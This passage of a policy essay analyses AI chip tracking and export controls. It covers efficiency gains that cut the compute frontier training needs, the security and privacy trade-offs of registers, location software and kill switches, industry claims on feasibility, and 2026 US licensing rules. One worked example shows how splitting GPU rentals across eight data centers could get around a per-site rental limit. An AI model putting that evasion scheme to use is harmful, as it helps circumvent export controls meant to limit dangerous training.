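Distributed training changes where the chips can be. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing a given level of AI capability requires, changes how many a project needs. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a certain capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, then after n years it takes

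FLOP needed = 10²⁶ ÷ 6ⁿ.

The last column below uses the same assumptions as before, 100 days of training at 40% of an H100's maximum speed.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7×10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8×10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6×10²³ | 130 |

At this rate, the work would drop below the EU threshold after about 15 months and below the treaty's limit after about 31. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the work would still drop below the treaty's limit, but after a little over four years.

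By the third year the two objections combine, because 4.6×10²³ FLOP is slightly less than Covenant-72B used. A network of that size could then do work that takes 29,000 H100s today, apart from the losses caused by averaging. But its operators would need to know the new methods, and leading companies keep many of theirs secret.

Recent disclosures suggest that training a leading model already takes less compute than outsiders had usually guessed. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model can therefore be among the best in the world and still fall below California's threshold.

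The next day, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong that this was bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. backslashN gave the example of Plan A, a proposal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. As backslashN understands the plan, publishing the research is safe because governments would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit it. If smaller clusters are enough, governments have more clusters to monitor and less time before an unmonitored project becomes dangerous.

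Vladimir Nesov, another user of the forum, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov guesses that training Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, and that improvements made since then would let someone match it with a third as much compute. If both guesses are right, training a model near the frontier still takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, or 29,000 H100s for 100 days. A government could get that many chips, but most criminals couldn't for now.

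Counting only the compute used to train a finished model also leaves out the experiments that led to it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. A secret project that had to discover its own methods would need many more chips than one that copied published ones. Publishing all research, as Plan A recommends, would remove much of that difference.

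### Keeping up with the frontier, losing a fixed capability

More efficient methods help the best-equipped developers too. Suppose a large company has a million H100-equivalents and a secret project has 10,000. If both become six times as efficient, the company still has 100 times as much computing power. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to adopt any useful method quickly and stay ahead. They don't expect export controls on chips to lose importance in the foreseeable future.

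But suppose that last year it took 30,000 chips to train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. After a sixfold gain in efficiency it takes 5,000, and the secret project now has enough. The company's lead is just as large, but it makes the weapon less dangerous only if the company's better models provide a defense. Tracking can therefore still show who is at the frontier when it can no longer keep a particular capability out of reach.

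This is a serious problem for a treaty against a specific danger, but it matters less for export controls, which aim largely to preserve a lead over China. In the terms used earlier, N falls sixfold a year, so U, the number of unrecorded chips that one actor could gather, would have to fall just as fast. Unregistered older chips wear out over several years, much too slowly for that.

Regulators could lower the compute threshold each year instead. To keep covering models as capable as those its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold covers today, the EU would have to lower it to about 2.8×10²³ FLOP in two years. A developer could reach that in 100 days with 80 H100s, which fit in ten ordinary servers, so the law would cover almost anyone with that much hardware. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because frontier models keep getting bigger. That makes sense for a rule meant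 to cover only the leading developers, but the models it exempts would become more capable every year.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would also restrict some AI research, which could slow the fall in the number of chips that dangerous training needs. A chip register can't help enforce those research restrictions, because it tracks chips rather than ideas for better algorithms.

### Running many copies

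Even if training needed few chips, running a model at scale might still take many. Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model's files doesn't give everyone its full power, because most people can't afford the specialized hardware to run it at scale. Governments could intervene when someone tries to run a model at that scale.

Producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Opus models use about 450 billion parameters for each token, which comes to 9×10¹¹ operations. At 40% of its maximum speed, an H100 could produce about 440 tokens a second, enough for nine copies writing 50 tokens a second each. It would probably support fewer, because memory often limits the speed before arithmetic does. By this rough calculation, a million copies would take at least 110,000 H100s, nearly four times as many as the 10²⁶ training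 run.

Running a million AI workers at once would take a detectable number of chips, at least until models need less computing power to run. But the 29,000 H100s that trained the model could run up to about 260,000 copies, and someone who wants a single copy's help with a weapon needs only a server or two. Copies also don't have to exchange updates as they do in training, so an operator can spread them across many sites with little loss of efficiency. A register of every chip would record hardware that a register of clusters could miss, but neither would show what the chips were running.

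## Security, privacy and trade costs

A government can track chips by keeping a register, by requiring software that reports where each chip is, or by requiring hardware that can disable a chip if it is in the wrong place. The risks differ greatly between these methods, and many published objections apply to only one of them.

| | Register | Location software | Disabling hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
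| What it does | Lists owners and addresses | Signs replies so that a server can time them | Slows or stops the chip |
| What an attacker could gain | A list of who has chips and where | False locations, possibly a way into the machine | The power to shut chips down |
| Works on chips already sold | Yes | On some, after an update | No |

### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia's August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* is the best-known criticism of hardware that can disable chips. A kill switch lets someone shut a chip down remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Nvidia argues that building either one into a chip would create a single point of failure. Anyone who learned to operate it could use it against every chip of that design, and the owners couldn't remove it. The company lists MRI machines and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its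 processors, but the Chip Security Act covers only data-center AI chips. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing such hardware, because foreign customers may not want a chip that the US government could switch off.

Nvidia compares such hardware to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while still letting the government decrypt them. Each message carried a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, from which officials could recover its encryption key. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which hosts coalitions of technology companies, an AT&T researcher exposed a major flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone included the chip.

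The researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper chip that let users lock the government out. The chip checked the access field with a code only 16 bits long, so a user could try random fields until a fake one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The user could then still encrypt messages, but officials could no longer recover the key. The Center is therefore wrong to describe the flaw as allowing unauthorized access through the backdoor, and Clipper is a better precedent for smugglers faking a chip's location than for hackers shutting down a hospital.

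The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location software has little in common with Clipper because it could be installed as an ordinary update and would have no access to the data a chip processes. It also cites a clause under which the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, and claims that the bill therefore forbids them.

The Chip Security Act doesn't require a kill switch, but Congress could still require one later, and manufacturers could still build one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that the Senate version told officials to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the House version, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now plans a bill for the new year that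 would require a license to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A licensing requirement can act as a kill switch even if a chip has no secret "off" command. The Center cites a 2024 proposal by the research organization RAND for offline licensing, in which each license allows a chip a certain amount of processing and the user has to renew it. An attacker who blocked renewals could stop chips without breaking into any of them, and a long failure at the licensing office would have the same effect.

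### Keys, firmware and servers

Location software without a kill switch still depends on secret keys. A thief who copied the register would get only the public keys, which can check signatures but not forge them. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told AI Frontiers that removing the secret key from a chip would take highly specialized tools. Extracting a key this way compromises only that chip. But if the manufacturer kept copies of all the secret keys, much as the government planned to do with Clipper, anyone who stole them could impersonate every chip.

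Firmware is a bigger worry because someone who could sign a malicious update could do much more than fake a location. Nvidia already issues firmware updates, so this danger exists even without tracking. But tracking would add code that responds to outside messages, and a flaw in that code might let an attacker in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that the same chips are used in American government and military systems, and that older chips could keep a flaw after manufacturers have fixed it in newer ones.

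The Action Fund answers that Nvidia's chips already offer remote attestation, a way to prove their identity and configuration to a distant party, and that large cloud companies use it. This makes the added risk smaller. However, companies that distrust attestation can leave it off today, and a legal requirement might remove that choice.

The servers that time the replies don't need any control over the chips, but an attacker who took one over could still report false times, making a smuggled chip seem to be in Singapore or a legitimate one seem to be missing. Using several servers run by different organizations would make this harder. An attacker could also flood the servers so that thousands of chips appeared to go silent. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that accepts corporate donations, notes that silence is ambiguous even without an attack, because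 the biggest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

In its blog post, Nvidia accepts optional software features that the user controls. These conditions would remove much of the security risk, but they would also let a smuggler turn the software off. The check would then mainly show which chips had stopped reporting, and someone would have to go and look for them.

### Region, owner and workload

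A ping shows roughly what region a chip is in, and a register shows who owns it and usually the address. Neither shows what the chip is computing. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that ping timing doesn't reveal the customer's work or even the chip's exact position, and the Action Fund puts the precision at about 50 miles. Both are right about the ping, but its imprecision doesn't protect the privacy of an owner whose street address is in the register.

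Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, warned in Tech Policy Press that tracking could expose sensitive locations. Under the Chip Security Act, the risk would mostly be to sites abroad, such as allied military laboratories and American facilities, because the Act does not cover chips in the United States. A worldwide register of chip locations would be a far more valuable target for attackers.

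A list of chip locations would be sensitive even if it didn't record what the chips were used for. Someone who stole a list showing 29,000 H100s at one address could work out that the owner was able to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days. That information would be useful to competitors and to an army choosing targets.

Leaving detailed records with the companies and collecting them only when a check fails could limit the damage. The Action Fund says the bill works this way, with companies alerting the government only to credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But Commerce could also keep its own record under the June 2026 text, and Stanciuc reported that BIS audits already use records from Nvidia's tracking software, so chip owners can't assume that the government will see the data only after something has gone wrong.

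The Action Fund also argues that operators already collect more revealing data. They monitor the power use and temperature of each chip, and patterns in power use can show when a company is training a model. This is a good reply to the claim that a chip's region is unusually sensitive, but a weaker defense of a central register, because operators don't normally give their monitoring data to a foreign government.

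Later laws could also expand what the register records. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the bill would have officials assess mechanisms that verify a chip's workload, and a 2024 CNAS report proposed that users report processing data to manufacturers. Adding each chip's workload to an existing register would be much easier than creating the register. Supporters of a treaty see this as an advantage, so customers who object to workload monitoring have a reason to oppose even a simple register.

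### Industry's two answers on feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, wrote to Congress in July 2025 with TechNet, another technology trade group. The letter called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review first, according to Transformer. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

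Foster, however, told *MIT Technology Review* that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He said the company never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it. Foster designed chips in an earlier career as a physicist, so he can probably tell a real technical obstacle from an excuse. But he also wants the bill to pass, and his is the only account of the conversations.

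His account fits what Nvidia has said and done in public. AI Frontiers reported that by May 2025 the company had acknowledged it would be technically feasible to develop a way to send limited data, including location. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Newsroom America writes that Nvidia confirmed the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

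A year later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less guarded, telling the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Transformer reported that in 2025 he said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, but at the hearing he acknowledged the smuggling, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

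Location software is feasible on at least the roughly 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers. Nobody has yet shown that it works on many millions of chips, or when a well-funded smuggler tries to fool it. Nvidia is now making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign cloud companies, so it no longer meets Nvidia's own 2025 standard that such software be optional and under the user's control.

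Huang also testified that no company can stop smuggling alone. This claim conveniently spreads the responsibility, but Nvidia would indeed be a poor sole enforcer, since it earns money from sales that a strict check might prevent. McGuire thinks the hearings illustrated the risk of leaving export enforcement to private companies.

The direct cost of location software looks small. CSIS cites estimates of under $1 million for the firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 timing servers. The highest yearly figure equals the price of about 50 AI servers at $250,000 each. Customers don't pay for Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). These figures exclude the staff and audits that CSIS expects exporters to need.

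Tracking chips with new hardware would cost much more than tracking them with software. CSIS says that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million and that major design changes usually take two to three years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that tracking would need extra components, use more power and slow chips down. This may be true of new circuits, but it is hardly true of a program that occasionally signs a short message.

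### Whether foreign buyers would leave

CSIS worries more about lost trust than about engineering costs. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American experts' claims that the chips could be used to track users or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and published its blog post soon afterward.

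The Chip Security Act was only a proposal when Beijing complained, so talk of tracking was enough to cause Nvidia trouble. But Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which gives it a reason to encourage suspicion of American ones. Its complaint is therefore poor evidence of how a buyer in Malaysia or Germany would react.

CSIS points to allied governments' doubts about the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or scaled back purchases, partly over fears that the United States could control the aircraft through its software. A government with that worry has good reason to refuse a chip with a kill switch, but much less reason to refuse one that reports its region. CSIS expects European and Israeli chipmakers to gain if American chips come with tracking, but it names no customer that has rejected an AI chip over location checks. In 2025 Transformer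 judged Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, to be far behind in quality and scale. Nvidia's new requirement should provide better evidence of whether tracking drives customers away, because foreign cloud companies will have to accept it or buy elsewhere.

### Licensing whole countries instead

Supporters say tracking is the gentler option, because a government that can't tell which chips go missing will restrict sales to everyone in a risky country. In November 2026 the United States restricted whole countries through a new Bureau of Industry and Security rule, which requires exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

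The exemption depends on a company's nationality rather than on good records. A Malaysian company that runs Fleet Intelligence on every chip would ordinarily need a license, while an American competitor in the same city would not. Tracking would expand trade as its supporters promise if Commerce granted licenses faster to companies that accept location checks, but the exemption gives companies no credit for accepting them.

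Singapore responded by calling itself a "trusted international business hub" and saying it was discussing the details with US authorities (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that two Singaporean ministries are studying the effects. The rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which pressures their governments to help enforce an American law. Industry and allies protested an earlier, much broader licensing plan, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and the Trump administration announced within four months that it would not enforce it. Allies have therefore shown clearer opposition to licensing than to tracking.

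The new rule also restricts renting out computing, which a location register does not. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in data centers in countries like Malaysia and Thailand. Providers already renting large amounts of computing to such companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license.

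Data centers can still rent smaller amounts of computing power to Chinese customers without a license. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises affected companies, puts the limit at 12 million points of "total processing performance" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure reflects both a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s per data center.

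Distributed training could get around this limit. Suppose a Chinese developer rented 750 H100s at each of eight data centers. After losing a third of the computing to averaging, it would have the equivalent of 4,000 chips, enough for about 1.4×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which exceeds the EU's threshold. The rule adds together "linked data centers" that share work and data as a unified whole, but it's unclear whether that includes separate providers whose only connection is one customer's training run. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's threshold and its method of adding up sites key issues for companies to raise before comments close on January 19, 2027.

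Enforcing the rental limit also requires more private information than a ping does. Providers have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, so someone also has to check what the rented chips are used for. People who oppose tracking on privacy grounds would therefore have trouble defending the rental limit as the milder alternative.

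Licensing and tracking both strain BIS. Licensing requires officials to review honest sales along with dishonest ones. Tracking lets them concentrate on chips that fail a check, but it also flags problems they may not have the staff to investigate. CSIS thinks BIS needs more investigators, including some in foreign hubs, whatever technology it uses. The agency didn't even draft the November rule. Its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council.

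Neither approach covers sales inside the United States to Chinese-owned companies. McGuire gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres can buy AI chips without a license and was reportedly a main supplier to Megaspeed. The Chip Security Act would cover those chips only once someone exported them.
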